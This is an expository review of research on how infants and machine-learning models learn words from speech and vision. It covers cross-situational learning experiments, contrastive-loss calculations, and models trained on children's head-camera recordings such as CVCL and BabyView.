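A learner has to learn the sounds of a language and its words together. Phonemes are the sounds that distinguish one word from another, as the vowels do in "bit" and "bat", so working out which differences in sound matter requires some knowledge of words. But words are made of phonemes, so learning words also requires some knowledge of phonemes. Seeing what people are talking about can help the learner with both.

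### An early robot that learned from sight and sound

Roy and Pentland (2002), in *Learning words from sights and sounds*, built CELL (Cross-channel Early Lexical Learning), one of the first systems to do this with recorded speech. They recorded six caregivers playing with their infants and seven kinds of toys: balls, shoes, keys, cars, trucks, dogs and horses. A robot with a camera on a movable arm took pictures of the toys from many angles. The system then received each utterance together with pictures of the toy in play.

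CELL turned the speech into a running estimate of which phoneme was being spoken, and each toy's outline into a statistical description of its shape. It searched nearby utterances for stretches of sound that recurred while a similar shape was in view, and treated each pair of sound and shape as a candidate word. It then kept the candidates with the highest mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing helps you predict another. "Dog" scores well because it tends to occur with dog shapes and not with others. "Look" recurs just as often, but it occurs with every toy, so hearing it doesn't help predict the shape.

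About 72% of the items CELL kept were real words, allowing for small extras such as an attached "the", and 57% were real words paired with the right kind of toy. It placed both word boundaries exactly in only 28% of cases. A comparison system that looked for repeated sounds without using the pictures scored 31%, 13% and 7% on the same three measures. Using the pictures therefore helped CELL find words as well as learn their meanings.

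CELL's task was much easier than a child's. It saw each toy alone, and its phoneme recogniser had already been trained on labelled English speech.

### Learning from raw sound

Newer systems do without the labelled phonemes. Some learn from sound alone, by predicting what comes next in a recording. In one study that Räsänen reviews, Lavechin and colleagues trained such a model on up to 3,200 hours of audiobooks, roughly the speech a child might hear in three years. To test whether it could tell phonemes apart, they played it two syllables, such as "bat" and "bit", then a new recording of one of them, and checked whether the model's internal representation of the new recording was closer to that of the matching syllable. It was right 75% of the time after 50 hours of training and 81% after 3,200. It did worse on words. After 3,200 hours, it picked real words over invented ones such as "pamp"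 only 63% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

Visually grounded speech models use contrastive learning to match photographs with spoken descriptions, without transcripts or marked word boundaries. Across many descriptions, the sound "dog" recurs with pictures of dogs while the surrounding words and the voices change. The speech encoder can make better matches by responding to that sound and ignoring the rest.

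Khorrami and Räsänen examined several of these models and found information about phonemes mostly in the early layers, syllables in the middle layers and words in the deeper layers. The models' internal activity also indicated word boundaries better than chance, although they had not been trained to find them. This supports the idea that a learner can discover words while looking for meanings, without a separate step to divide speech into words. In another study, a model trained on English responded mainly to nouns, which are also common in children's early vocabularies. Models trained on still photographs learned verbs poorly, probably because a photograph shows little of an action.

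These models learn from more helpful descriptions of scenes than parents usually give. One early model was trained on 111,400 spoken descriptions. Khorrami and Räsänen reduced how often each of 80 common objects was named to match what researchers had observed in infants' homes, giving their model the equivalent of two, four or six months of naming. It still learned words, but only if it was first trained on the equivalent of six months of speech without pictures. When objects are rarely named, a learner may need to know the sounds of the language already to recognize a repeated word. The image encoder also had self-supervised training beforehand, so the model had learned from both images and speech before it linked the two.

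The speech in that experiment still came from picture captions, and speech recorded in real homes is harder to learn from. Lavechin and colleagues' sound-only model showed an advantage for its native language after training on audiobooks, but lost it when they trained the model on recordings from devices that children wore. The model regained part of that advantage when they helped it separate speech from other noise and one speaker from another.

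### What a transcript does for the learner

Most models trained on children's head-camera video avoid these problems because they receive the speech as text. In a transcript, "dog" is the same three letters whether a parent whispers it or shouts it over a running tap, and spaces mark where it begins and ends. Vong and colleagues' results with Sam's recordings therefore show that a model can link words to what a child sees when someone else has already transcribed the speech into separate words.

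Räsänen and Khorrami made the opposite simplification in 2019. They used about three and a half hours of real speech from infants' recordings but replaced the pictures with hand-made labels of what the infant was attending to. Their model showed the first signs of learning words and speech sounds. As of March 2026, Räsänen knew of no study that had used both the real sound and the real pictures from children's lives on a realistic scale.

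## Linking a word to the thing it names

A learner that can pick out the animal in a scene and the word "dog" in a sentence still has to connect the two. One scene is rarely enough, because a room with a dog in it also contains a ball, a floor and somebody's feet. But many of these change from one scene to the next, so the learner can work out what a word names from which things are repeatedly present when someone says it. This is called cross-situational learning. The simplest version only requires counting how often each thing appears with each word, and the neural networks trained on children's recordings do something very similar.

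### Counting scenes

Suppose a child hears "dog" in three scenes and adds one to the count of everything in view each time:

| Scene | In view | Dog | Ball | Cup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | dog, ball | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | dog, cup | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | dog, ball | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The dog and the ball are tied after the first scene. The dog is ahead after the second, and after the third it has 3, compared with 2 for the ball and 1 for the cup.

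Raw counts can still mislead. The floor was in view all three times, so it also has a count of 3. To rule it out, the learner has to use the scenes in which nobody said "dog". Suppose the child's day has 100 scenes. The floor is in all of them and the dog is in five, and people say "dog" in only three scenes, all with the dog in view. They therefore say "dog" in 60% of the scenes with the dog, compared with 3% of scenes overall, a ratio of 20. For the floor, the ratio is 3% to 3%, or 1, as expected by chance. The same ratio rules out words like "look", much as mutual information did in CELL.

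In *Calculating Probabilities Simplifies Word Learning*, Nematzadeh, Beekhuizen and colleagues compared several learning rules of this kind. Some use counts, and others use conditional probabilities such as the 60% above. Under each rule, the possible pairings compete in a different way.

### What people can learn in a few minutes

In *Rapid Word Learning Under Uncertainty via Cross-Situational Statistics*, Yu and Smith (2007) tested whether people can learn which word names which object by combining evidence from many trials. They showed 38 students pictures of unusual objects, such as a rasp and a facial sauna, while a synthetic voice spoke invented words. Nothing in a trial indicated which word went with which picture, but each word's object was always on the screen when the word was spoken. In each condition, the students heard 18 words, six times each, in less than six minutes. They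 then chose the object for each word from four pictures, so guessing would give 4.5 correct answers out of 18 on average.

| Words and pictures per trial | Possible pairings per trial | Trials | Average correct out of 18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 54 | more than 16 |
| 3 and 3 | 9 | 36 | more than 13 |
| 4 and 4 | 16 | 27 | almost 10 |

The lowest score includes some lucky guesses. A student who knew seven words and guessed the other 11 would get almost 10 right. Still, many students had said before the test that they were sure they had learned nothing.

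In a second experiment, with 28 new students and four words per trial, Yu and Smith varied the size of the vocabulary. The students got 5.1 words right out of nine after hearing each one eight times, and 5.5 after hearing each one 12 times. With 18 words and only six repetitions, they got 9.5 right. A larger vocabulary helps because it makes coincidental pairings rarer. With nine words, a particular wrong object appears alongside a given word in three out of every eight trials on average, compared with three out of every 17 when there are 18 words.

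In *Infants rapidly learn word-referent mappings via cross-situational statistics*, Smith and Yu (2008) ran a simpler version with 55 infants aged about 12 and 14 months. On each of 30 slides, the infants saw two brightly coloured shapes and heard two words, such as "bosa" and "manu". The session covered six words in less than four minutes. The researchers then showed two shapes, repeated one word four times and measured where each infant looked, while the mother kept her eyes shut so she couldn't give the answer away. On average, 46 of the 55 infants looked longer at the right shape. Each age group showed a reliable preference for four of the six words.

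So one-year-olds can combine information across scenes, at least when each scene contains two objects on a white screen. But the infants looked only slightly longer at the right shape, and Smith and Yu pointed out that an infant might do this just from associating the word more strongly with that shape than with the wrong one, without having concluded that the word names it.

### Ruling meanings out

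A learner can rule out possible meanings instead of counting. *A computational study of cross-situational techniques for learning word-to-meaning mappings* (Siskind, 1996) presents an algorithm that does this for whole sentences, including their verbs. For each word, it keeps one set of ideas that must be part of the meaning, which starts empty, and another of ideas that could be, which starts with every idea. The algorithm receives each sentence with several guesses about what the speaker meant.

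In Siskind's example, the learner hears "John took the ball" and has three guesses: John made the ball come to him, John wants the ball, or John moved his left arm to the ball. It already knows that "took" involves causing something, and has narrowed down the other words a little. It then reasons as follows:

1. "John wants the ball" involves no causing, so it can't be what the speaker meant. The guess about the arm includes the idea "left", which none of the four words could supply. Only the first guess survives.
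2. The surviving guess contains no wanting and no arm, so the learner removes both ideas from what any of these words could mean.
3. Some word has to supply the idea of going to someone. Only "took" still could, so that idea must be part of its meaning.
4. The ball appears once in the guess, and the word "ball" already accounts for it. "John" therefore can't mean the ball as well.

Two more rules combine the ideas in the right order, so that "took" means the person who causes the movement also receives the thing.

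Every word the learner knows makes the next sentence easier to interpret. The algorithm learns slowly at first, but eventually needs to encounter a new word only once or twice to learn it, even though its rules never change. Children also learn words faster over time, and since the algorithm does so with fixed rules, their speedup need not mean that they have acquired a new method.

However, a single misleading scene can make elimination discard the right meaning for good. A companion paper, *Learning Word-to-Meaning Mappings* (Siskind, 1997), gives the example of a crying child who hears "Daddy will be home tomorrow" when Daddy is not there. Strict elimination would then rule out Daddy as the meaning of "Daddy". Siskind's full algorithm responds to a contradiction by creating a second sense for the word. The algorithm keeps the new sense if later sentences support it, which is how it learns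 that "left" is both a direction and a form of "leave". Otherwise, it eventually deletes the new sense.

Siskind tested the algorithm on artificial sentences, with a standard run of 1,000 words and ten possible meanings per sentence. He presented the result as proof that such a method can work, but did not claim that children use it. The algorithm also received concepts as ready-made symbols, so it did not have to recognize objects, such as a dog in a picture.

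### One guess at a time

Both methods require the learner to remember many possibilities for each word. In a third method, the learner remembers only one, keeping a guess while it fits and guessing again when it fails. In the three scenes above, a learner who first guesses "ball" drops that guess in the second scene, which has no ball, and picks the dog or the cup. If every guess is random, including the first, a learner using this method ends up with the dog seven times out of eight. A good score at the end of an experiment could therefore come from remembering many possibilities or only one.

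The two accounts make different predictions about the course of learning. If learners accumulate evidence, their accuracy should rise gradually, and the order of the scenes should not affect the final result. If they keep a single guess, an informative first scene should help far more than an informative last one, and they should have no second choice after a wrong guess.

Medina, Snedeker and colleagues (2011), in *How words can and cannot be learned by observation*, tested these predictions with real scenes. They took 288 silent 40-second videos of parents talking to infants aged 12 to 15 months and inserted a beep where the parent had said a particular common word. Adults then tried to guess the word. In 90% of the videos, fewer than a third of the adults guessed correctly. At least half guessed correctly in only 7% of the videos, and in all of those the word was a noun for a whole object,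 such as "bag" or "horse". This 7% is close to the tenth of BabyView utterances that Frank and colleagues judged to refer to something visible.

In the main experiment, 64 adults saw five videos for each word, mixed in with the videos for other words. An invented word replaced each beep so that viewers could tell which videos belonged together. Some groups saw one clear video and four unclear ones, in different orders. When the clear video came first, 37% of the final answers were correct, compared with 9% when it came third and 10% when it came fifth, although all these groups had seen the same five videos by the end. A group that saw only unclear videos didn't improve.

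These results are strong evidence against a learner with a perfect memory for counts, but they don't fit the simplest single-guess learner either. Someone who merely drops a failed guess should do equally well on the clear video wherever it comes in the sequence, but 66% of answers to it were right when it came first and only 22% when it came last. Medina and colleagues suggest that a failed guess leaves some confusion. Consistent with this, accuracy on the last, clear video rose to 47% when people took a break of one to three days before seeing it, presumably because they had forgotten their earlier guesses. A learner who accumulates associations but remembers them imperfectly might show similar effects, so the experiment doesn't rule out every kind of counting.

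Trueswell, Medina and colleagues (2013) then tested the question with simple pictures again. Adults heard new words used as names for familiar objects and clicked on the object they thought each word named, according to lecture slides on the study (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2022). The critical trials followed a wrong choice. Since the right object had also been in view the first time, anyone who had stored it as an alternative should now do better than chance. Trueswell and colleagues concluded that people had not stored it, and called this way of learning "propose but verify".

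Other studies suggest that the strategy people use to learn words depends on how hard the task is. Smith, Smith and Blythe (2011), in *Cross-Situational Learning*, found that people rigorously eliminate possible meanings when there are few of them. When there are many, or when the words are interleaved, people rely on an approximation based on frequency. They proposed that one simple associative mechanism underlies both strategies. Medina and colleagues objected that this work had not considered whether people were remembering a single guess.

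Frank and colleagues still describe the evidence as mixed. They cite later work by Woodard, Gleitman and Trueswell (2016), who reported that two- and three-year-olds track a single meaning. Yurovsky and Frank (2015) tried to combine the accounts by proposing that a learner remembers the favoured guess well and the alternatives less well, and forgets more of the alternatives as the number of objects and the delay increase. This would explain why results from experiments with two shapes on a screen seem to conflict with those from cluttered living rooms. If so, the single-guess account probably also describes much everyday learning, where there are many objects and the next "dog" may be hours away.

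### The same calculation in a neural network

A neural network trained on video has one embedding for the frame and one for the utterance, with no list of the things in view to count. Vong and Lake describe contrastive learning as a way to do cross-situational learning with these embeddings. In their basic model, each word has its own embedding, and the utterance's embedding is the average of its words' embeddings. When training moves "look at the dog" closer to a frame, the embeddings of all four words move a little. Over many utterances, "dog" keeps moving towards frames with dogs, while "look" moves towards frames of every kind and doesn't end up near any particular kind.

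Training needs a number that is small when the pairs match well. The network takes a batch of *N* frames **v**ᵢ, each with its own utterance **u**ᵢ, and computes the similarity *s*ᵢⱼ between every frame *i* and every utterance *j*. It then treats each frame as a multiple-choice question: which of these *N* utterances goes with it? To turn similarities into probabilities, the network has to make them positive and make them add up to 1. An exponential does the first and division by the total does the second:

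*p*ᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ᵢₖ/τ)

The temperature τ controls how much a small difference in similarity matters. The network should give the true utterance a high probability, so the loss for a frame is −log *p*ᵢᵢ, which is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows as it falls. Averaged over the batch, this gives

*L*(frame) = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ log [exp(*s*ᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ/τ)]

Suppose a frame of a dog has a similarity of 0.6 to its own utterance, "look at the dog", and 0.2 and 0.1 to two others in the batch. With τ at 0.2, the calculation runs as follows:

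| Utterance | Similarity | Divided by 0.2 | Exponential | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "look at the dog" | 0.6 | 3.0 | 20.09 | 0.82 |
| "drink your milk" | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.11 |
| "where are your shoes" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.07 |

The loss is −log 0.82, or 0.20. If all three similarities were equal, as they might roughly be before training, each probability would be 0.33 and the loss would be 1.10. With the same similarities as in the example, the true pair would get a probability of only 0.44 at a temperature of 1, but 0.996 at a temperature of 0.07. Frank and colleagues start at 0.07 and then let the network adjust the temperature.

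Calculus gives the size of each correction. Training pulls the true pair together with a strength proportional to 1 minus its probability (here 0.18) and pushes each wrong pair apart with a strength proportional to that pair's probability (here 0.11 and 0.07). The network's most likely mistakes therefore get the largest corrections, and what it already gets right changes little.

The full loss also matches each utterance against the *N* frames, and averages the results from the two directions. Both directions are necessary. The first penalises an utterance that resembles every frame, because its similarity to a frame it doesn't belong with lowers the probability given to the correct utterance. In the same way, the second penalises a frame that resembles every utterance. These penalties correspond to the two corrections in the counting example, one for words like "look" and one for things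 like the floor. With enough data and sufficiently flexible encoders, the similarity divided by the temperature approaches the logarithm of the ratio used in that example, plus a constant.

This kind of network is closer to the learner who counts than to the one who guesses, because each pairing adjusts many associations slightly. But Frank and colleagues train their network by going through the same recordings 20 times in random order, which no child can do. Its success shows that the recordings contain the information needed to link words to things, but it isn't evidence about how many meanings a child keeps in mind.

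### Treating silence as evidence

Training requires the other utterances in a batch because a network rewarded only for bringing true pairs together could give every frame and every utterance the same embedding. Every similarity would then be 1, and the network could not tell a dog from a shoe. The contrastive loss penalizes this solution because every utterance gets an equal probability. In a batch of 256, the size that Frank and colleagues use, the loss would be about 5.5.

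Vong and colleagues call these other pairs implicit negative evidence. Training treats "drink your milk" and the dog as a mismatch because the parent said the words at another moment, even though nobody labeled the pair that way. For most pairs, this is correct.

It fails when two utterances in the batch are both about dogs. For example, "the dog is sleepy", taken from another frame, might replace "drink your milk". If the network has learned the word "dog" well enough to give both dog sentences a similarity of 0.6 to the picture, the probability of the true pair falls to 0.48 and the loss rises to 0.73. The push against "the dog is sleepy" is 0.48, compared with 0.04 for the sentence about shoes. As the network learns "dog" better, training pushes harder to separate the picture from a sentence that describes it well.

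This will happen often with common words. If one utterance in a hundred mentions a dog, an utterance that does so has a 92% chance of sharing its batch of 256 with at least one other. The harm is limited because the utterance paired with a dog frame mentions dogs much more often than a randomly chosen one does, so on average training still strengthens the correct association. But the network can also reduce its loss by using details that distinguish the two dog scenes, such as the colour of the rug, which don't help it learn the word. It may be prone to do this when trained on only a few hundred hours of video from the same few rooms.

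### Matching part of the picture

BabyMind scored an utterance mainly by its best match among the segmented objects. This is a form of multiple-instance learning, which treats the frame as a collection of regions, of which at least one should fit the utterance. Frank and colleagues use a simpler version. They divide each frame into a four-by-four grid, compare the utterance with all 16 regions and keep only the highest similarity:

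*s*(frame, utterance) = max over regions *r* of cos(**v**ᵣ, **u**)

The network then adjusts the match between the utterance and that one region, and the rest of the frame has no influence.

The method can also choose among video frames, as BabyMind did. Frank and colleagues let the network choose the best of 11 frames, from five seconds before the utterance to five seconds after. Choosing among regions and choosing among frames both had small benefits. Choosing among regions helped only some models with some training set sizes, and choosing among frames mainly helped models whose vision encoders had already been trained on web images.

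One reason may be that the network chooses a region using only what it has learned so far. Early in training, the region that scores highest for "dog" may be a cushion. Training then brings "dog" closer to the cushion, which makes the cushion more likely to score highest again in the next frame that contains it. Medina's viewers had similar trouble with a wrong first guess, although a network is trained on enough frames without the cushion to recover. Taking the maximum also gives wrong pairs more chances to match by accident, since any of the 16 regions can produce a high score.

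### The dog and its leash

More data doesn't help with things that always occur together. Suppose the child only ever sees the family's dog and its leash together. The dog and the leash then have the same count for the word "dog" and the same ratio of 20, and no calculation on these scenes can show which one the word names.

The contrastive loss has the same difficulty. Suppose an encoder describes each frame with three numbers, for how much dog, leash and ball it contains. Every dog frame also shows a leash, so it is (1, 1, 0), and every ball frame is (0, 0, 1). A word's score for a frame is found by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. The word embedding (1, 0, 0), which means dog, scores 1 on dog frames and 0 on ball frames, and (0, 1, 0), which means leash, gets the same scores. The loss is therefore identical, and training doesn't favor either. If the word's embedding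 starts at zero, each correction changes its first two numbers equally, so the word ends up meaning dog and leash in equal parts. A photograph of a leash alone would then match "dog" just as well as a photograph of a dog without a leash.

Multiple-instance learning can make this worse if the dog and the leash fall in separate regions. The network keeps only the region that best matches the word, so whichever region scores slightly higher at the start receives all the corrections. The network might well link the word to the leash, because the leash looks much the same in every frame, while the dog's appearance changes as it sits, runs and turns its back.

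A four-picture test would miss the error if the dog wore a leash and the other pictures showed a spoon, a chair and a car. To detect it, the tester has to include pictures of a dog without a leash and a leash without a dog.

The learner needs the same kind of scene. If the leash hangs in view in five more scenes where nobody says "dog", its ratio falls from 20 to 10 while the dog's stays the same. The contrastive loss can use those scenes too, because their utterances come from moments without the dog. A raw count can't use them, because it only records what is present when someone says the word. It can separate the dog from the leash only if someone says "dog" when the dog is off its leash. Siskind's rules can also separate the two if the learner already knows the word "leash". On hearing "the dog has a leash", the learner can assign the leash to that word, which leaves the animal for "dog".

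## What models have learned from children's own recordings

Contrastive learning can link the word "dog" to dogs only if the recordings contain enough scenes that distinguish the dog from its leash, the sofa and other things in the house. Since 2024, researchers have trained models on children's head-camera video to find out whether it contains enough of these scenes.

### Sixty-one hours from one child

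Vong and colleagues used 61 hours of recordings, made when Sam was 6 to 25 months old, to train a model called CVCL (Child's View for Contrastive Learning). The recordings cover about 1% of his waking hours and yielded 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. The researchers first trained the model's vision encoder on Sam's video without labels. They then froze nearly all of the encoder and trained a final layer together with one embedding per word. The model started with no list of possible objects and no rules about what words tend to mean.

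In each of two tests, CVCL had to match a word to one of four pictures. The first test used frames from Sam's recordings and 22 words for things he often saw and heard about, such as "ball", "crib" and "stairs". The list included "cat" but not "dog", as might be expected in a household with two cats. The second test used photographs of single objects on a white background and 64 words, including "dog". The table gives the percentage of correct answers; guessing would give 25%.

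| Model | Scenes from Sam's recordings | New object photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVCL | 61.6 | 34.7 |
| CVCL with frames and utterances shuffled | 26.7 | 25.6 |
| CVCL with an untrained vision encoder | 38.0 | 23.4 |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million web pairs | 66.7 | 99.4 |
| Classifier trained on labelled pictures | 81.6 | 90.7 |

The shuffled model learned almost nothing from the same frames and sentences, so CVCL's knowledge came from which words occurred with which scenes. The model with an untrained vision encoder learned a few words, such as "sand" and "car", perhaps because colour and texture are enough to recognise the things they name.

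CLIP beat CVCL by only five points on Sam's scenes, but this test understates the gap between them. A frame labelled "kitchen" may also show a table and a floor, so even a perfect model would lose points. Vong and colleagues also ran a version with 15 words that don't overlap in this way. On photographs of single objects, CLIP made almost no mistakes, while CVCL scored above 50% on only 16 of the 64 words.

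CVCL's accuracy also depended on which photograph of an object it was given. For four words that the researchers illustrate, "butterfly", "bucket", "button" and "spoon", accuracy was between 60% and 100% on the best photograph and between 0% and 13% on the worst. A model like this links a word such as "spoon" to only some of the ways a spoon can look.

The classifier in the last row of the table used the same kind of encoder as CVCL, trained on Sam's video and then frozen, but it learned from labelled pictures instead of a parent's talk. It got 90.7% of the object photographs right, so the encoder could tell the objects apart. CVCL's main problem was applying a word it had learned from a spoon in a cluttered kitchen to a spoon on a white background.

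With 1% of the available labels, the classifier still scored 65.9% on Sam's scenes, slightly above CVCL. Vong and colleagues estimate from this that one labelled example is as informative as at least seven from natural speech. Even so, they found that many words needed only ten to a hundred natural examples.

CVCL did best on things that look much the same each time, such as cars and cribs, and worse on hands and toys, which vary more. It could still handle some variety, since its single embedding for "stairs" was close to two separate groups of pictures, one indoors and one outdoors. The same might happen with "dog" if a child often saw both a poodle and a Labrador.

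### Repeating the experiment with three children

To check whether CVCL's results depended on something peculiar to Sam's home, Vong and Lake trained separate models on recordings from Sam, Alice and Asa, using the automatic transcripts. Each model had a vision encoder trained only on video from the same child. For a second test within one household, they trained one model on the videos of Sam's that students had already transcribed by hand and another on the rest.

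The new four-picture test for each child had 41 categories, with 100 trials per category. The words covered clothes, food, body parts and rooms as well as toys. Most of the frames came from videos kept out of training, because a model trained on home video of a particular afternoon may recognise the afternoon rather than the object. For Sam, some training and test videos overlapped, so his results are a slightly weaker check.

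Vong and Lake also varied how the model handled sentences. One version averaged the word embeddings, as CVCL had, and added some information about word order. Another used a small transformer, a network that can give some words more weight than others depending on the context. A third used the transformer and also had to predict the next word. All three learned links between words and things from every child's recordings. Their accuracy differed only modestly and varied more from child to child, partly because the recordings differ in how well what is said matches what is in view.

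So Sam was not a lucky exception, though three psychologists' homes say little about how much the results would vary among families in general.

### Forty-eight children and two kinds of vision

The largest experiment of this kind used the 2026.1 release of BabyView, with 2,441 hours of recordings from 48 children and about 1.69 million pairs of frames and utterances. CVCL had mixed together how well a model processes images and how well it links words to them. Frank and colleagues wanted to separate the two, so they froze pretrained vision encoders and trained only the word embeddings and one layer connecting those embeddings to the images.

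All the encoders learned by the same self-supervised method, a recent version of DINO, and came in three sizes. Half had trained on about 1.7 billion internet images and the rest on 9.7 million BabyView frames. The main test was nearly the same as CVCL's harder one, with 60 object photographs of the same kind.

With the largest internet-trained encoder, the model scored 81.6%. Models with encoders trained on BabyView did better than chance once they had enough pairs, but they scored far lower at every amount of data. Their scores were about the same as those Vong and Lake had found.

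The BabyView encoders could tell the test objects apart in clean photographs. For each category, Frank and colleagues averaged the embeddings of its photographs and checked whether each photograph was closer to its own category's average than to the averages of three other categories. All the encoders did this almost perfectly. The check is lenient, because each photograph contributes to the average it has to match, but the result agrees with the 90.7% that the classifier reached on CVCL's encoder. Both results suggest that an encoder can separate clean photographs of dogs and spoons and still fail to place a dog half hidden behind a chair near a dog on a white background, in which case a word learned from the first picture doesn't carry over to the second.

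The internet-trained encoders might have won because the test photographs resemble internet pictures. To check this, Frank and colleagues made another test from 603 BabyView frames, taken from videos they had excluded for not being in English. The BabyView encoders had trained on those videos, because their training data was not filtered by language, so this test should have favoured them. The internet-trained encoders still won clearly.

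When the total number of pairs was the same, models trained on recordings from one child or a few did about as well as models trained on recordings from many. Orhan and Lake similarly found that adding video from two more children barely improved an encoder trained on Sam's.

### A tenth of the talk does most of the work

Frank and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial vision-language model, to rate how strongly each utterance referred to something visible in the frame paired with it. The model rated 10% of these pairs as aligned. In about 7% of all pairs, the utterance named the visible thing, and most of the other aligned utterances were remarks like "look at that!" Two people checked 1,500 of the ratings. Allowing for the errors they found, the true share of aligned pairs may be about 16%.

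Training only on the roughly 172,000 aligned pairs raised the best model's score from 81.6% to 88.8%, while training on everything else greatly reduced accuracy. When Frank and colleagues instead removed an equal number of unaligned pairs, matched for sentence length and noun frequency, accuracy rose slightly. Most of the training pairs were therefore useless or mildly harmful for learning these nouns.

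The unaligned talk did help the model learn which nouns are related. The researchers compared the closeness of the model's noun embeddings with adults' judgments of how related the nouns are. The correlation reached 0.31 with all the data and was lower with the aligned pairs alone. A simple model that learned only from which words occur together in the same utterances reached 0.45. A learner who hears "The dog needs his dinner" in an empty hallway can connect dogs with dinner without seeing a dog.

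A child has no outside model to pick out the useful sentences, so the 88.8% score applies only to a learner that can already tell which sentences to attend to. The ordinary training run, which used all the speech, is a fairer comparison with a child.

### Why other models trained on BabyView scored near chance

These results seem to contradict EgoBabyVLM, in which models trained on BabyView barely beat guessing. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, since one test offered two pictures and the other four. If a model knows a share *k* of the words and guesses the rest with a chance *g* of being right, its score is *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*. Solving for *k* gives

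*k* = (score − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

This puts the tests on roughly the same scale, though real models have partial knowledge of many words.

| Model | Source of its vision | Test | Score | Guessing | Implied share known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EgoBabyVLM, BabyView | BabyView | nouns, 2 pictures | 52.0% | 50% | 4% |
| EgoBabyVLM, captions | captioned images | nouns, 2 pictures | 77.5% | 50% | 55% |
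| CLIP | web | EgoBabyVLM, whole test | 78.8% | 50% | 58% |
| CVCL | Sam's video | 64 objects, 4 pictures | 34.7% | 25% | 13% |
| Frank and colleagues' best model, all pairs | web | 60 objects, 4 pictures | 81.6% | 25% | 75% |
| CLIP | web | 64 objects, 4 pictures | 99.4% | 25% | 99% |

The gap between 4% and 75% is still large, but at least three differences between the experiments help to explain it. The most important is that the EgoBabyVLM models had to learn visual features from BabyView, so the right comparison is with the models that used BabyView encoders, which also did poorly.

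The EgoBabyVLM models also learned from less data, fewer than half a million pairs compared with 1.69 million. Frank and colleagues' weaker models performed clearly above chance only when trained on larger amounts.

The tests also differed in difficulty. The EgoBabyVLM test might show a dog beside a cat, while the object test might show a dog beside an umbrella, a trumpet and a rug. Lin and colleagues also included both common and rare words from the training vocabulary. The two CLIP rows show the effect of these differences, with a model trained on web data scoring almost perfectly on one test and far from perfectly on the other.

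Neither experiment refutes the other, and alignment was a bottleneck in both. Testing the models with internet-trained vision on the dog-and-cat pictures would allow a more direct comparison. The models' scores would probably fall, but it isn't clear by how much.

### Do children need built-in knowledge to learn nouns?

Some psychologists think children could not learn words without special assumptions, such as that different words have different meanings. In Science News' *How do babies learn words?*, the psycholinguist Evan Kidd, who did not take part in the CVCL study, called it an elegant demonstration that infants may not need many specialised built-in mechanisms. He seems right to a point, since a general-purpose method without those special assumptions learned some nouns from 1% of a child's waking life. That result is hard to reconcile with the view that no such method could begin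 to learn words.

The larger experiment makes vision, rather than word learning, the harder thing to explain. Its best model learned most of the test words, but it relied on an image encoder that had been trained on 1.7 billion images. At one image per second and 4,000 waking hours a year, a person would need about 118 years to see that many. Children must therefore get good vision in some other way. Frank and colleagues leave open whether children learn it from experience or partly inherit it, and whether it comes before words or develops with them.

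BabyZWM learned to outline objects from BabyView video by predicting motion, which makes it more plausible that children learn their visual knowledge from experience. DINO encoders may therefore have failed on the same kind of video because of their training method, and the recordings may contain enough information. If an encoder trained to predict motion in such video supported word learning as well as internet-trained encoders do, there would be less reason to assume that children start with visual knowledge. If it didn't, there would be a stronger case that children inherit something useful or that head cameras miss something.

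Even a perfect score would not show that children learn this way. Most of these models ignore word order, all receive text instead of speech, and none can ask what something is called. The tests also cover almost only concrete nouns. Children learn verbs and other relational words too, and Frank and colleagues expect learning those to depend more on the rest of the sentence.

### Children speed up and the models do not

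The models also differ from children in when they learn. To compare them, Frank and colleagues converted the training data into waking time. By that measure, the whole training set equals roughly seven months of a child's life.

The children's scores are estimates from vocabulary checklists filled in by thousands of parents, on the assumption that a child who knows a word always picks the right picture and otherwise guesses. At 12 months, children know few of the 40 words that appear both on the checklists and in the object test, although they have had more experience than the models. They improve very quickly during the second year. The models start learning from the first few thousand pairs and improve more gradually.

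The mismatch also appears with harder words. On a vocabulary test for children aged 5 to 12, the best model scored only 48%, and children again improved much faster with experience. Some of the test words never occurred in the recordings, which lowered the model's score.

Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, measured more carefully how children's word learning speeds up. He starts from a common analogy in which each word is a bucket that gains a drop each time the child hears it, and the child learns the word when the bucket is full. Vocabulary can grow faster and faster even if every drop is the same size, because many buckets may fill at around the same time. So a growth spurt alone doesn't show that children have become better learners.

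To find out whether the drops get bigger, Frank models the probability *P* that a child says a word as

*P* = exp(θ − δ) / (1 + exp(θ − δ))

where δ is the difficulty of the word and θ is the child's ability at age *t*:

θ = ξ + κ log(*t*/*a*₀) + log *H*

Here ξ is how efficiently the child learns in general, *a*₀ is a reference age and *H* is a constant for waking hours. The odds that the child says the word, *P*/(1 − *P*), grow in proportion to *t* raised to the power κ. If κ is 1, twice the experience doubles the odds, so early and later experience count equally. If κ is above 1, later experience counts for more.

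Frank fitted this model to repeated checklists for 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. Estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across the five datasets. If a child has a 10% chance of saying "dog" at 18 months, the chance at 24 months would be 13% with κ at 1 and 70% with κ at 10.6. Children also need to hear words they learn later far fewer times. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo.

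He then trained small language models on 24 million words of speech to children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard, and tracked how well they predicted each word as training went on. The corresponding values of κ were around 1. They were still around 1 when he trained separate models on amounts from half a million to 24 million words, so repeated passes through the same text cannot explain the result.

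The two values of κ don't measure quite the same thing. Parents reported which words their children said, so some of the increase may come from children getting better at speaking, while the language models only had to predict text. But this effect would have to be very large to bring 10.6 down to 1. The language models' lack of visual grounding doesn't seem to fully explain the gap either, since Frank and colleagues' models did have pictures and their learning curves were still much flatter than the children's.

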